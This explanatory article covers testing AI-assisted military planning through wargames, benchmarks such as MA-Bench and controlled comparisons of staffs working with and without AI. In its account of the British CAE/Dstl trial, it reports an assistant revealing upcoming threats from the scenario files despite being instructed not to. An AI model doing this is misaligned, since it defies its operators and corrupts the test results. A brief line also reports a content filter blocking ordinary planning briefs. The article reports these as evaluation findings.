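# Testing and improving AI-assisted military planning with wargames

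## Wargames, staff planning and the AI tools under test

A wargame is a model of conflict in which players make decisions for opposing sides and face the consequences, without moving real forces. Armed forces have used wargames for two centuries to train officers and find weak points in plans, and they now also use them to test software. Military headquarters have begun to plan with AI programs that draft parts of a plan, check them, or compare alternatives. These programs are built on mathematical optimisation or on language models (systems that can read and write text after being trained on large amounts of it). In a wargame, planners have to use such a program under a deadline while an enemy opposes them.

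The software is already in operational use. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) says that observers have reported AI in the planning of the recent American operations in Venezuela and Iran, and that Admiral Cooper, who heads US Central Command, confirmed it. Whether the software improved the plans is unknown, since nobody can rerun an operation without it.

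### What a staff does

The commander of any sizeable force has a staff of officers who analyse, plan and coordinate on the commander's behalf, each with a speciality such as intelligence, operations or supply. Armies set out the order of this work in doctrine. NATO's current version is *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026). The US Army has its own, the military decision-making process. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* takes junior leaders through much the same steps, chapter by chapter.

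An invented mission shows how the steps fit together. A brigade, a force of a few thousand soldiers, is ordered to take a road bridge within 48 hours so that the division behind it can cross the river. NATO wrote its doctrine mainly for much larger headquarters, but the same logic applies to a brigade. As a rule of thumb, NATO allows a headquarters no more than a third of the available time to reach a decision, because the units below it need the rest for their own planning. So the brigade staff has about 16 hours.

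The staff begins with **mission analysis**, setting out the tasks, limits, facts, assumptions and risks before it tries to solve the problem. In NATO's method, the staff makes a deduction from each important fact and then draws a conclusion from it. For example, if a bridge bears 30 tonnes and the brigade's tanks weigh 60, the tanks cannot use it, so the army's portable bridging equipment has to travel near the front. Where the staff lacks a fact, it may make an assumption, such as that the river will stay low, but only if the assumption is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. It may not simply assume that the enemy's artillery will pose no threat. The step produces a short statement of who does what, when, where and why.

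Next comes **course of action development**. A course of action (COA) is one candidate way of carrying out the mission, developed far enough to compare with others. The staff first works out what the enemy might do and then sketches its own options. One is to drive straight up the main road and rush the bridge. Another is to send a battalion across a ford upstream at night and take the bridge from the far bank. NATO sets five tests of whether a COA is viable:

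- feasibility: the time, space and resources allow it;
- acceptability: the likely gain is worth the expected cost;
- completeness: it covers who, what, when, where, why and roughly how, and follows doctrine;
- exclusivity: it differs enough from the other options to make a comparison worthwhile;
- suitability: it accomplishes the mission and keeps to the commander's guidance.

If the ford is too deep, the night crossing fails on feasibility. A third option that only delays the road attack by an hour fails on exclusivity. The exclusivity test matters more when planners use AI, because a language model can produce ten fluent variations on a single idea in a minute.

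In **COA analysis** the staff plays out each surviving option, move by move, against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous responses. An intelligence officer usually plays the enemy. Against the road attack, the most dangerous response is to blow up the bridge as the first vehicles come into view. When the staff plays this through, it finds that its bridging equipment is four hours back, behind the fuel trucks, and moves it up. The staff then records the result in a synchronisation matrix, a table of which unit does what at which time.

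In the **comparison**, the staff judges the options against criteria the commander has chosen, using the same weights for each option. The road attack is faster, but the ford gives a better chance of taking the bridge intact. The commander makes the **decision** and can accept an option, change it, merge two, or ask the staff for another. Here the commander picks the ford and adds a feint along the road. The staff then writes the **orders**, and the battalions start their own planning.

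Staffs vary a good deal in how well they do this. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, reported that observers at US Army training centres consistently see better results from staffs that practised the process beforehand. In *War-Gaming*, Schuler, a serving captain, calls COA analysis the least understood step and says the Army seldom exercises it. This complicates tests of planning tools, because a tool that seems to help a great deal may only be making up for a step the staff never learned.

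### Two meanings of "wargame"

To a staff officer, "wargaming" often means the COA analysis just described, in which the staff improves its plan by playing it against the enemy it expects. Elsewhere the word means a game staged to learn or teach something. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) warns against treating the two as synonyms, since COA wargaming is only one application of the technique. In a U.S. Army bulletin, Schuler complains that the mid-career course for American officers teaches wargaming only as an elective on educational games, and not as it applies to COA analysis.

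In the planning step, the people who wrote the plan also control both sides, and they play to improve it. A staged game has a sponsor with a question, and usually a separate opponent and a referee. By convention, the side whose plan is being tested is Blue and its opponent is Red. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* divides staged games into learning games, which give the players experience, and analytic games, which give the sponsor information. A test of a planning tool is an analytic game, and the staffs' plans are part of the evidence.

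One kind of wargame can take place inside the other. In a staged game, Blue's staff may use an AI tool to wargame its own courses of action before a separate Red team attacks the resulting plan. A claim that AI "made wargaming five times faster" could then mean that this tool helped the planners finish a step sooner, or that different software helped the referee rule more quickly.

An exercise is an event in which a real headquarters or unit practises its work, with or without a live opponent. NATO Allied Command Transformation distinguishes exercises from wargames by their purpose. Evaluators generally judge participants in an exercise on how well they follow their training and procedures, while a wargame encourages players to try something new. A headquarters under assessment therefore has little reason to risk using unfamiliar software. Sources differ, though, on whether a wargame can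 involve real forces. The British handbook calls the US Navy's fleet manoeuvres between the world wars "live wargames", while Wargame Developments' *Wargaming* quotes a definition by the game designer Peter Perla that excludes the activity of actual forces. Perla's definition is more useful for testing, because using real units changes the cost, the safety rules and the number of times anyone can repeat the event. A tabletop exercise doesn't involve actual forces either, but it is mainly a discussion. Britain's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub (DEWH) ranks it between a facilitated discussion and a full adversarial wargame.

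A computer simulation without players calculates the results of a plan from a set of rules, with nobody reading the situation and changing course. Wargames often use simulations to work out losses or movement, but NATO Allied Command Transformation reserves the word "wargame" for games with human decision-makers and classes thousands of automated runs as analysis. This distinction is harder to apply now that language models can act as players. The word still fits a game between models, because such a game has opposing decisions and consequences, but the results describe the behavior of models rather than officers.

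### The tools

When the Pentagon launched its Thunderforge programme in 2025, DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* reported that the military wanted software to digest large volumes of information, draft plans and orders, and wargame and compare COAs. These tasks cover nearly every step of the bridge mission. The available tools fall into roughly four kinds, and many products combine them.

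The simplest tool is a chat assistant on a classified network, a language model that officers can question about secret documents without sending them to the public internet. The brigade's planners might ask it what limits the division's order places on them. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, had Microsoft's Copilot summarize a handbook and a mission report and found the summaries good. But when they repeated a conversation on another day, Copilot gave different suggestions for no apparent reason. The model was an early one and later models are far more capable, but some variation is still normal because of how language models generate text. Two staffs with the same order and the same assistant can therefore start planning from different statements of the problem.

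A COA generator, such as the research system COA-GPT, produces candidate plans from the mission, the available forces and the terrain. For the bridge, it might propose the road attack and the ford crossing, with timings for each.

Other tools set several AI agents to criticise a plan. An agent is a language model that has a role and some data and can work through a task in several steps. One agent might review the ford plan in the role of a supply officer, and another in the role of the enemy commander. These tools are useful when they raise objections the staff had missed, but officers also spend time on objections that turn out to be wrong.

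Optimisation software is older and narrower. An officer states a quantity to minimise and the constraints, and the program searches for the best allocation. Suppose 240 light vehicles must cross, the bridge takes 60 an hour and the ford 20. Sending everything over the bridge takes four hours. Sending 180 over the bridge and 60 through the ford takes

$$\frac{180}{60} = \frac{60}{20} = 3 \text{ hours},$$

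and no other split is faster. The answer is exactly right for the problem as stated. If the ford turns to mud after fifty vehicles and nobody told the program, it is the right answer to the wrong problem. For logistics of this sort, Johansson and Riihonen doubted that language models add much to the software that already exists.

### Four places for AI in a game

AI can serve in a wargame as the planner's aid, the opponent, the note-taker, or the referee who decides what each move achieves (by judgement, by rules or by calculation). In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), the Australian practitioner James Moorhouse describes all but the first as fairly normal for teams that have put the time in. He says models play a decent though imperfect Red (the opponent), help with rulings, record what players say and do, and draft the report. ARI's policy brief *Wargaming Needs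 AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready* describes slower progress, with automated help for referees still far from ready and American defence wargaming still mostly manual. The two accounts are compatible, because Moorhouse also says that any practitioner can start on a laptop tomorrow but that changing a whole organisation is a much bigger job. AI is also used before play begins, for example to write scenarios. Magnuson (2026) reported that NATO had used it for the first time, on a small scale, to help organise a major exercise.

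When a wargame tests whether an AI tool helps a staff to plan, only the planner's aid is under test. The opponent, the referee and the notes are used to measure its effect. Suppose the same model serves as planner's aid, referee and note-taker, and its outputs wrongly treat a ford as passable for heavy trucks. It recommends the ford, rules that the trucks got across and records a success, so the plan wins and the game doesn't reveal the error. A human referee who knew the river would have stopped the trucks on the first turn.

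An event at the US Army Command and General Staff College on 12 November 2025 shows how easily the roles overlap. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, a Small Wars Journal article by instructors and students there, reports that 32 officers in two groups spent three days developing courses of action and then played them through with an AI agent built for the purpose. The officers entered their moves in a spreadsheet. The agent returned rulings of 800 to 1,200 words with losses, new positions and the state of supplies, and it also produced Red's reactions. The groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand managed two at most. The agent also pointed out a fuel shortage on the sixth turn that the supply planners had not noticed.

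So one agent was referee, opponent and planner's aid. The nine turns are mainly evidence that it could referee quickly. The fuel warning is better evidence that it helped with planning, although the shortage arose in the agent's own tally of fuel use. The agent also underestimated the enemy's missile salvos, so the students had to make the enemy more lethal, and earlier versions of the set-up had favoured Blue. Most plans look good against a weak Red and a lenient referee. The event may well have been a valuable class, but it cannot show how much the AI improved the plans.

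A cleaner design gives every staff the same opponent, referee and recorder, all independent of the tool, and varies only the planning aid. Because the referee knows both sides' hidden plans, an AI system that referees should share no memory with the one advising Blue. If evaluators will judge the tool from an AI summary of the players' discussion, someone should keep the recording.

### From Kriegsspiel to software tests

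Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son devised *Kriegsspiel* (German for "wargame"), a set of rules for manoeuvring troops on a map. The chief of the Prussian general staff saw it in 1824 and recommended it to the whole army. The Naval Postgraduate School describes later versions, after 1870, in which an umpire decided engagements from experience and reasoned debate instead of rules, a form known as free Kriegsspiel. According to CIMSEC, a maritime security forum, US Army schools took up wargaming after the Civil War, and Lieutenant McCarty Little built a wargaming curriculum in the early years of the US Naval War College.

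The closest precedent for today's tests is a British game of 1905, which the UK Ministry of Defence handbook describes. Major General Grierson spent five months playing out a German attack on France in real time. The Admiralty had expected 42 ships to carry the army across the Channel in seven days. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. Britain revised its mobilisation plans as a result. Between 1942 and 1945, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit had officers command convoy escorts while looking at the board through a narrow screen, so that they knew no more than they would at sea. Its games suggested, correctly, that U-boats were getting in among the merchant ships instead of firing from outside the convoy. Nearly all the handbook's military cases are successes, so although they show what kinds of problems a game can reveal,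 they can't be used to estimate how often games reveal them.

A cheaper way to test a planning tool is with a written exam. The tester gives the tool the bridge order, asks it for the limits and risks, and marks the reply against an answer key. A hundred tools can take the same exam, but it has no enemy who responds to the plan. McCarty Little attributed the power of wargames to "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room", and a US Marine Corps Commandant, in guidance quoted by CIMSEC, called practice against a thinking enemy arguably the greatest gap in the training of leaders.

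A game also has a team use the tool with too little time. An officer who could check every statement the assistant makes in a free afternoon will check only a few in forty minutes. A supply officer may spot an error in the mission analysis, or six colleagues may copy it into their parts of the order. And because game time passes, a staff that left its bridging equipment at the back has to deal with the consequences for the rest of the game. But a game can't be repeated exactly, because players choose differently each time and chance affects the outcome, so a single game can show that a failure is possible but not how probable it is.

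## Choosing the question and the kind of test

The question "Does the AI help?" is too broad to test, because a tool may speed up one planning step but slow down the next, or help a lieutenant but hinder a colonel. Testers have to specify the planning step, the users, the conditions they work under, the measure, and the result that would change a decision.

Suppose a company offers the brigade in the bridge example an assistant that reads orders and drafts the mission analysis. The chief of staff asks, "Does it improve our planning?" and sets aside an afternoon for the officers to try it on an old order and fill in a questionnaire. Almost any outcome would count as a yes, because nobody has said what result would make the brigade turn the assistant down. The officers may also like the drafts because they read well, and not notice that one left out the bridge's weight limit.

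A better question is whether a brigade staff using the assistant misses fewer critical tasks and limits in an unfamiliar order than an equally experienced staff without it, while making no more false statements. Each staff gets five hours to analyse the order, and the one using the assistant has had two days' training on it. Before the test, two officers who won't take part list the critical points in the order, perhaps twenty of them, and the chief of staff writes down what the brigade will do after each possible result. If the staffs with the assistant miss at least a third fewer points, the brigade adopts it. If they do no better, the brigade uses it only for summaries, and if they make more false statements, the brigade sends it back.

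The measure is usually the hardest part to choose. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts military work with programming, where each problem a model solves has a price. An operation has no such price, because success means balancing the mission against the risk to the force while the intelligence keeps changing. A single number is therefore seldom enough, and it helps to pair a measure of what the tool should improve, such as missed points, with a measure of what it might damage, such as false statements.

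CNA, an American research organisation that helped the Naval War College with an experiment, distinguishes experiments by whether their purpose is to explore an idea, test a hypothesis, or demonstrate that something is feasible. The afternoon with the questionnaire is a reasonable way to explore, and it might demonstrate that the assistant runs on the brigade's network. Citing it as proof that the assistant improves plans would be misleading.

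### Four kinds of test

Suppose the assistant tends to omit the requirement that the portable bridging equipment travel near the front. How much a tester learns about this fault depends on the kind of test.

The cheapest test is the written exam described earlier, which grades **written products**. If the answer key includes the bridging equipment, the marker sees at once that the draft omits it, and can check every new version of the tool for the same omission. But the marks don't show how much harm the omission would do, or whether an officer reading the draft would have caught it.

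The tester can run the plan in a **simulation** to see the effect of a flaw. The simulation might show, for example, that the column reaches the river and waits four hours for its bridge. The paper on COA-GPT, the plan generator mentioned earlier, evaluated plans by the outcomes of simulated battles. Once a simulation exists, the tester can run it hundreds of times at little expense, but the results depend on what the programmers put in. If they left out the bridge's weight limit, tanks that are too heavy for the bridge will still cross it. A scripted enemy also won't search for the plan's weak point.

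In a **staff game with a live opponent**, the tester can see whether the supply officer notices the missing equipment in time and, if not, whether Red uses the four hours. Such a game occupies a dozen or more officers for days, so few organisations can run it many times, and differences in skill between the teams can easily hide the tool's effect.

A **headquarters exercise** adds slow networks, night shifts, visitors and a general waiting for a briefing. It is the best way to find out whether busy officers open the assistant at all. It gives only weak evidence about whether the assistant improved the plan, because many other things change at the same time and there is usually no second headquarters for comparison.

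Cheap tests should come first mainly because they allow more tries. If a tool makes a certain serious error in one brief out of ten, a single game has a 90% chance of missing it. Thirty written briefs all miss it with a probability of only

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04.$$

The tester can then correct the fault, or watch for it in the game. CNA considers single large operational games poorly suited to testing hypotheses, partly because they take so much time and money. Computer simulation need not come before the wargame, however. A tutorial from I/ITSEC, an American conference on military training and simulation, lists wargames first and says that the best tool depends on the stage of the effort. If no suitable simulation exists yet, a small game on a paper map may well be cheaper.

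A poor mark in a written test should not always rule out an assistant. One that writes an incomplete mission analysis on its own might still be useful for criticising an analysis that officers have written. A tester interested in that use should grade its criticisms.

### MA-Bench, a written test of mission analysis

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) is the most thorough written test of military planning so far, but it covers only one step, mission analysis. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve documents, including an order, intelligence summaries, lists of forces and legal annexes. The packets range from about 36,000 characters to 243,000, the length of a short novel. The experts deliberately included unconfirmed reports and contradictory figures. The model receives the whole packet and must write a mission analysis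 of at most 3,000 words under twelve headings.

Two good staffs would write different briefs, so the experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail items instead of a model answer, with 74 to 170 for each crisis. Of these, 1,100 are requirements that a sound brief should meet and 157 are mistakes that it should avoid, such as reporting a tentative judgement about who was behind an attack as confirmed fact. Some items depend on information in one document, some require combining several documents, and the rest require judgement because the answer isn't in any of them. In one crisis, American forces are protecting Cuban civilians while preparing plans for regime change that await a political decision. The brief should recognise that these two aims conflict and that the staff must keep them separate.

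Each requirement has a weight of 9, 5 or 2 according to its importance, and each mistake has a penalty of 5 or 9. The score is

$$S = \frac{\text{weights of requirements met} - \text{penalties for mistakes made}}{\text{weights of all requirements}}.$$

For the bridge mission, a short rubric might give 9 points for concluding that the tanks need portable bridging equipment, 5 for stating when the division has to cross and 2 for noting that the river may rise. It might deduct 9 for reporting an unconfirmed ford as passable. A brief that meets the first two requirements and avoids the mistake scores (9 + 5)/16 = 0.875. A brief that meets all three but makes the mistake scores (16 − 9)/16 = 0.44, so one serious error more than halves the score of an otherwise complete analysis. The score is negative if the deductions exceed the points earned.

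Marking more than a thousand briefs by hand would take too long, so a language model, GPT-5.6, judges them. It compares each brief with the items, without seeing the packet, and lists the items the brief fails, with a reason for each. To check the model's judgments, four qualified planners marked 190 of the same verdicts. They split two against two on 26, and the model agreed with the majority on 78% of the other 164.

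Some of that agreement would arise by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The judge's kappa against the planners' majority was 0.54, while pairs of planners averaged 0.43 with each other. Adding the judge to the panel as a fifth marker barely changed the panel's overall kappa, from 0.42 to 0.41. So the judge marks about as consistently as a planner does, although planners are not very consistent.

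The judge and the planners agreed less about mistakes than about requirements. On the 22 items about the most serious mistakes, the planners' majority found the mistake in 9% of cases and the judge in 45%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the disagreement to confusing wording, because a "pass" on these items meant that the brief contained the mistake. Whatever the cause, the counts of mistakes are less trustworthy than the counts of requirements met.

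The team tested twenty models, most of which wrote three briefs for each crisis. The best, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right (counting the mistakes it avoided) and scored 0.574. Grok 4.6 followed with 0.540 and Claude Opus 5 with 0.514. With only ten crises, each score is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the order at the top could easily change. Claude Fable 5.1 lost points because its provider's content filter cut off nine of its fifty briefs, a problem a headquarters would want to know about before an operation.

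Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58% of the requirements whose answers were in one document, 49% of those that combined several documents, and 33% of those that needed inference. Scores were highest on constraints, at 72%, and lowest on working out what the commander still needs to know before deciding, at 31%.

About six in ten of the unmet requirements were omissions. Under 2% were classed as wrong or unsupported statements, although the sorting used keywords and left more than a quarter unclassified. In one brief, Claude Opus 5 three times cited a paragraph that names seven partner governments, but wrote "willing regional partners" instead of naming them. A reviewer who checks each sentence against its source would find nothing wrong with that. To find an omission, the reviewer needs a list of what the brief should contain, so a staff has good reason to write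 its own list before reading the machine's draft.

The word limit accounts for some of the omissions. When the team removed it, the average score rose by about 0.10, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first with 0.699. Previously, 27 of the model's 30 briefs had exceeded the limit and lost their endings. A headquarters willing to spend time reading longer drafts should therefore test without the limit, but scores correlated much more strongly with length when there was no limit.

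No human staff took the test, so there is no basis for calling 62% a poor mark for a planner. The planners marked the models' briefs but wrote none themselves, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. Nor did anyone check whether experienced planners would prefer to work from the higher-scoring briefs. Readers can use the scores to rank the tools roughly and find their weaknesses, but not to conclude that a staff would do better without the tools.

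Three of the benchmark's four authors work for Scale AI, which sells AI planning tools to the military. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), posted on the company's blog in January, promotes teams of AI agents over language models alone for military planning. Low scores for single models fit that sales pitch. However, the team published every packet, item and verdict, so competitors can check the marking. Future models may train on the published answers, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since the test. A brigade choosing a tool today would do better to borrow the method, write a packet or two of its own, and keep them private.

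### Comparing models with people

Human examiners can rate models much more favourably than a benchmark does. US Army War College's *Can AI Pass the USAWC* (2026) reports that faculty panels gave four commercial models the college's end-of-course oral examination, and that no examiner failed any of them. Students need at least a B for their grasp of the course concepts, for strategic thinking and for communication. Gemini 3.1 was among the models that passed, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro came seventeenth out of twenty on MA-Bench, with 41% of the items right. Both results can be sound, because an oral examination gives credit for arguing well about broad questions, while MA-Bench gives none for style and takes marks off for every important detail missing from a long packet.

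In the Greek study *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026) gave the same ten battle scenarios to three models and six officers. The officers were two new second lieutenants, two captains and two colonels. The researchers took the scenarios from a maker of wargame miniatures and removed names, dates and places so that the models could not simply remember the battle. Everyone answered the same series of questions about strengths, opening moves, knock-on effects and the outcome. Two markers, who did not know which answers came from machines, compared the answers with a list of 30 facts for each scenario. The markers' agreement was good (kappa 0.77).

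The study's main measure, the F1 score, combines the share of a participant's statements that were correct with the share of the listed facts the participant mentioned. A perfect score is 1.

| Participant | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Best officer (a captain) | 0.893 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.874 |
| GPT-o3 | 0.865 |
| Lowest-scoring officer (a second lieutenant) | 0.847 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.806 |

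Claude took about 56 seconds per scenario, and the second lieutenants took about two hours and forty minutes. Reviewers found the officers better at reading terrain and the best models better at following consequences through several steps.

Weaknesses in the design make the close scores hard to interpret. The study had six officers and reported no significance tests, so the gap between the captain and Claude could be due to chance. Each model answered every scenario five times, and only the fifth answer counted. The journal article says that the team fixed this rule beforehand, but the preprint, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025), says that the team chose the fifth answer because it was more coherent and complete. If so, the models had five attempts at each scenario, while the officers had only one.

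The answer key is also flawed. The article describes all ten scenarios as historical battles, but they include two that never happened, a clash between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Germany in 1977 and a Soviet advance on Tito's forces in 1969. The "correct" outcome in those two can only be the game designer's, and the models' failure to recognise them is no evidence of how well the team had disguised the battles. The study does support the modest claim that by 2025 good models could explain a described battle about as fully as officers could. None of the participants had to write a plan that a brigade could carry out.

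Whether a model outperforms people can depend on which people are tested. For *WGSR-Bench*, a test from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew 1,208 questions from records of games on a Chinese wargaming platform. They also recruited about 150 volunteers of different skill levels. On questions about what to do next, elite players scored 92.3, experts 80.7, the best model (GPT-4.1) 60.0 and ordinary participants 45.0. On predicting an opponent from past behaviour, even ordinary participants (77.9) beat the best model (49.1). The models tested are all old now, and the gaps may have closed.

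Yin and colleagues also had a language model play the wargame itself, against the platform's demonstration opponents. Its average win rate ranged from 5% to 65% over sixteen scenarios. In one scenario it lost every game against the Red opponent and won every game against the Blue one, for an average of 50%. A reader who saw only that average would think the model and its opponents were evenly matched, so a test that involves play should have the tool play both sides and report the results for each side separately.

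### Putting a person at the keyboard

A headquarters usually wants to know whether an officer does better with a model than without it. A contest between a model and an officer doesn't answer this, because it only shows which of them does better alone. The US Air Force's DASH experiments compared military teams working with and without AI. A smaller British trial shows how much a tester can learn in ninety minutes per person.

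*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by researchers at the simulation company CAE and at Dstl, the UK defence ministry's laboratory. Ten CAE employees without military experience had to protect a sensitive site on a computer map. Each could send out a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. An assistant built on OpenAI models from 2024 suggested the next step and answered typed questions. Each participant did one easy and one hard session with the assistant, and one of each without it. The easy sessions had five threats, one after another, and the hard ones had fourteen that could overlap. The order of the sessions varied so that practice would not favour either condition.

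| | Easy, without AI | Easy, with AI | Hard, without AI | Hard, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |

The assistant brought no measurable gain. In the hard sessions, people investigated fewer threats when they had it, and the drop is too large to put down to chance. The other differences between having and not having the assistant could easily be due to chance. Eye-tracking data show a possible reason for these results. Participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text, and in the hard sessions their time watching the map fell from 386 to 312 seconds. They asked it only about one substantive question per session.

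The result depends heavily on the measure. The researchers read the assistant's suggestions and found most of them credible, so it might have passed a written test. If they had counted only resolved threats, they would have concluded that the assistant made no difference. They found the harm only because they also counted investigations and recorded where people were looking.

The trial provides little evidence about trained officers with hours to plan, because the participants were new to the work, the task was simple, and the assistant did not know where the units were. But any staff that has to read a second screen while a situation develops could face the same competition for attention, and the trial revealed this problem before anyone had brought in a headquarters staff for testing.

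It also exposed a fault in the set-up. The assistant had read the scenario's configuration files, and when participants asked, it sometimes told them which threat was coming next, even though it had been instructed not to. In a test of whether a tool improves planning, such a leak would make the tool look far better than it is. The tester should keep the scenario's script out of the tool's reach rather than rely on telling the tool to ignore it.

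## Comparing staffs that plan with and without AI

A headquarters that wants to know whether an AI assistant improves its planning needs at least two staffs working on the same mission, one with the assistant and one without. The staffs without it form the **control arm**, a term from medical trials. Suppose the staff with the assistant notices on the first evening that the bridging equipment is too far back. If the control arm notices at about the same time, the discovery is no evidence that the assistant helped. If the control arm never notices, the assistant may have helped, but the first staff may also just have had a better supply officer.

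Designing a fair comparison mostly means ruling out other explanations for any difference between the staffs. The US Air Force's three DASH experiments in 2025 produced results that heavily favoured the AI, but they did not rule out several of these explanations.

### Who forms the control arm

At the US Army Command and General Staff College, fourteen students carried out a mission analysis by the usual method while two others did it with AI agents they had built. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the fourteen took about five hours and the pair took two, or roughly 70 hours of officers' work against 4. An instructor and a student at the college, who wrote the paper, judged the pair's brief to be 60% equivalent to the staff's, or 90% if they left out the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw.

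The two teams differed in size as well as in tools. Two people spend little time briefing each other or waiting for a colleague's slides, so a pair without AI might also have finished early, though probably with a less detailed brief. A second control group of two unaided students would have shown how much of the time saved came from the agents. The scoring was a problem too, because 100% meant an exact match with the human brief. The authors thought the agents' problem and mission statements were clearer than the students', but any difference from the human brief lowered the score, even if it was an improvement.

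Training can also bias a comparison. In the test proposed earlier for the brigade, the officers get two days' training on the assistant. If they spend those days on practice missions, they also get practice at planning, and Kuczynski's observers saw better work from staffs that had practised. The control arm should therefore spend two days on the same missions with its ordinary tools.

The college's November 2025 wargame, with its nine turns against two, had this flaw. The groups with the AI agent took a two-hour class on instructing it and had a standard spreadsheet for their moves and a map with a reference grid. Small Wars Journal lists these preparations among the conditions for the event's success. A good spreadsheet and a gridded map would probably speed up a staff working by hand too. The nine turns were also the combined total for two groups. If each group played its own game, it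 completed four or five turns, little more than twice as many as the fastest teams working by hand.

The control group should keep the software it normally uses, since almost any AI assistant looks good when compared with officers who have lost their usual search tools. A German experiment handled this well. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave soldiers 50 news articles about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria and half an hour to answer questions for a commander. They randomly assigned 14 soldiers to a tool with AI search and summaries, and 15 to the same interface with the AI switched off, where they searched by keyword. Both groups had the same briefing and on-screen clock. Seven experienced analysts, working without AI or a time limit, wrote the reference answers.

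The group with AI scored higher overall, but the gain came from questions with fairly short, factual answers. On questions that called for a longer argument from ambiguous sources, the AI made no significant difference. The study also included two trick questions, and the AI search answered both incorrectly. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the attack, although none had. A tester who asked only factual questions would have overrated the tool, so a brigade's test should include points the staff has to infer as well as points it can look up.

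### Separate staffs or swapped conditions

Because Nitzl and colleagues used separate groups, nobody could carry a lesson from one condition into the other. But staffs differ in skill, and with only two or three in each condition, one excellent planner can determine the result. Researchers can reduce this risk by pairing staffs of similar experience and tossing a coin to decide which staff in each pair gets the assistant.

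Alternatively, every staff can work both ways, on two different missions. This compares each staff with itself, but the order then matters. Suppose a staff finds 10 of the 20 critical points in its first mission and, through practice alone, 13 in its second. If every staff uses the assistant second, a useless assistant will seem to help staffs find three more points. Having half the staffs use the assistant first corrects for this.

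| | First mission (bridge) | Second mission (port) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff A | without AI: 10 points | with AI: 13 points |
| Staff B | with AI: 10 points | without AI: 13 points |

Staff A seems to gain three points from the assistant and Staff B seems to lose three, so the average effect is zero, which is correct. Each mission is also planned once with the assistant and once without, so the average would still be correct if the port mission were harder.

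In the British trial with ten civilians, Price and colleagues ordered the sessions with a Latin square, a schedule that puts each condition in each position about equally often. In the sessions without AI, they left the assistant's window on the screen but inactive, so that the layout stayed the same.

Swapping doesn't remove every effect of order. A staff that starts with the assistant may remember the assistant's checklist and use it in the second mission. The staff then does better without the assistant than it otherwise would, which makes the assistant look less useful than it is. Using separate staffs is safer if users are likely to learn from the tool.

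Order can also matter because the testers learn as they go. *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (2026), a civilian study, compared three ways of planning a software project over three successive two-week periods: AI alone, people alone, and people reviewing an AI's draft. The researchers designed the mixed method only after analysing the results of the other two, so it would be hard to tell whether a good result came from the mixture itself or from what they had learned by then. The client chose the better product without knowing how the team had planned it, a strength that most of the military comparisons seem to lack.

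### Blind grading

Graders who expect AI to do well or badly may judge the same plan differently if they know whether AI was used, so a blind comparison hides this from them. Removing the names from the plans is seldom enough. A language model's draft may be recognisable from its phrasing and layout, and the staff college pair's brief would have been recognisable from its missing maps. Someone who takes no part in the grading can put all the plans into one template and redraw the maps in one style. After the grading, the tester should ask the graders to guess which plans used AI. If they guess right much more than half the time, the grading was not really blind.

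The referee and the Red team also should not know which plan was made with AI. Red players who believe they face a machine's plan may look for the mistakes they expect a machine to make, and attack that plan harder than the other.

At least two or three people should grade each plan separately, using criteria they settled on before seeing any of the plans. Planners agreed only moderately even when they used the written pass/fail items of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, and they would probably have agreed less on a looser question, such as whether a plan is "viable".

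### How many games are enough

Suppose the brigade's division runs five paired games, and in each, two well-matched staffs plan the river crossing against the same Red. If the staff with the assistant gets its vehicles across sooner in all five, the result would seem conclusive.

A simple check is the **sign test**, which counts only who won each pair. If the assistant made no difference, each pair would be like the toss of a coin. The chance that all five would favour the assistant is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. Five wins for the control arm would have been just as surprising, so a two-sided test counts both possibilities:

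$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625.$$

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05, so five wins out of five fall just short of significance. Six out of six give p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031, which is significant. If the control arm wins one pair, the AI-assisted arm must win eight pairs out of nine to reach significance.

Six pairs are the minimum, and a good assistant would often fail with so few. One that wins 80% of pairs in the long run has only a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of winning all six. With twenty pairs, it can lose up to five and still pass, and its chance of passing rises to about 80%. But twenty pairs require forty separate staffs, which very few organisations can spare.

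The division can gain precision with less effort. The sign test ignores the size of each win, and a test that uses the sizes often needs fewer pairs. The division could also compare many staffs on mission analysis alone, which takes an afternoon, and keep the full game for a few of them. The tester should fix the number of pairs in advance, because someone who keeps adding games until p drops below 0.05 will eventually get there by luck.

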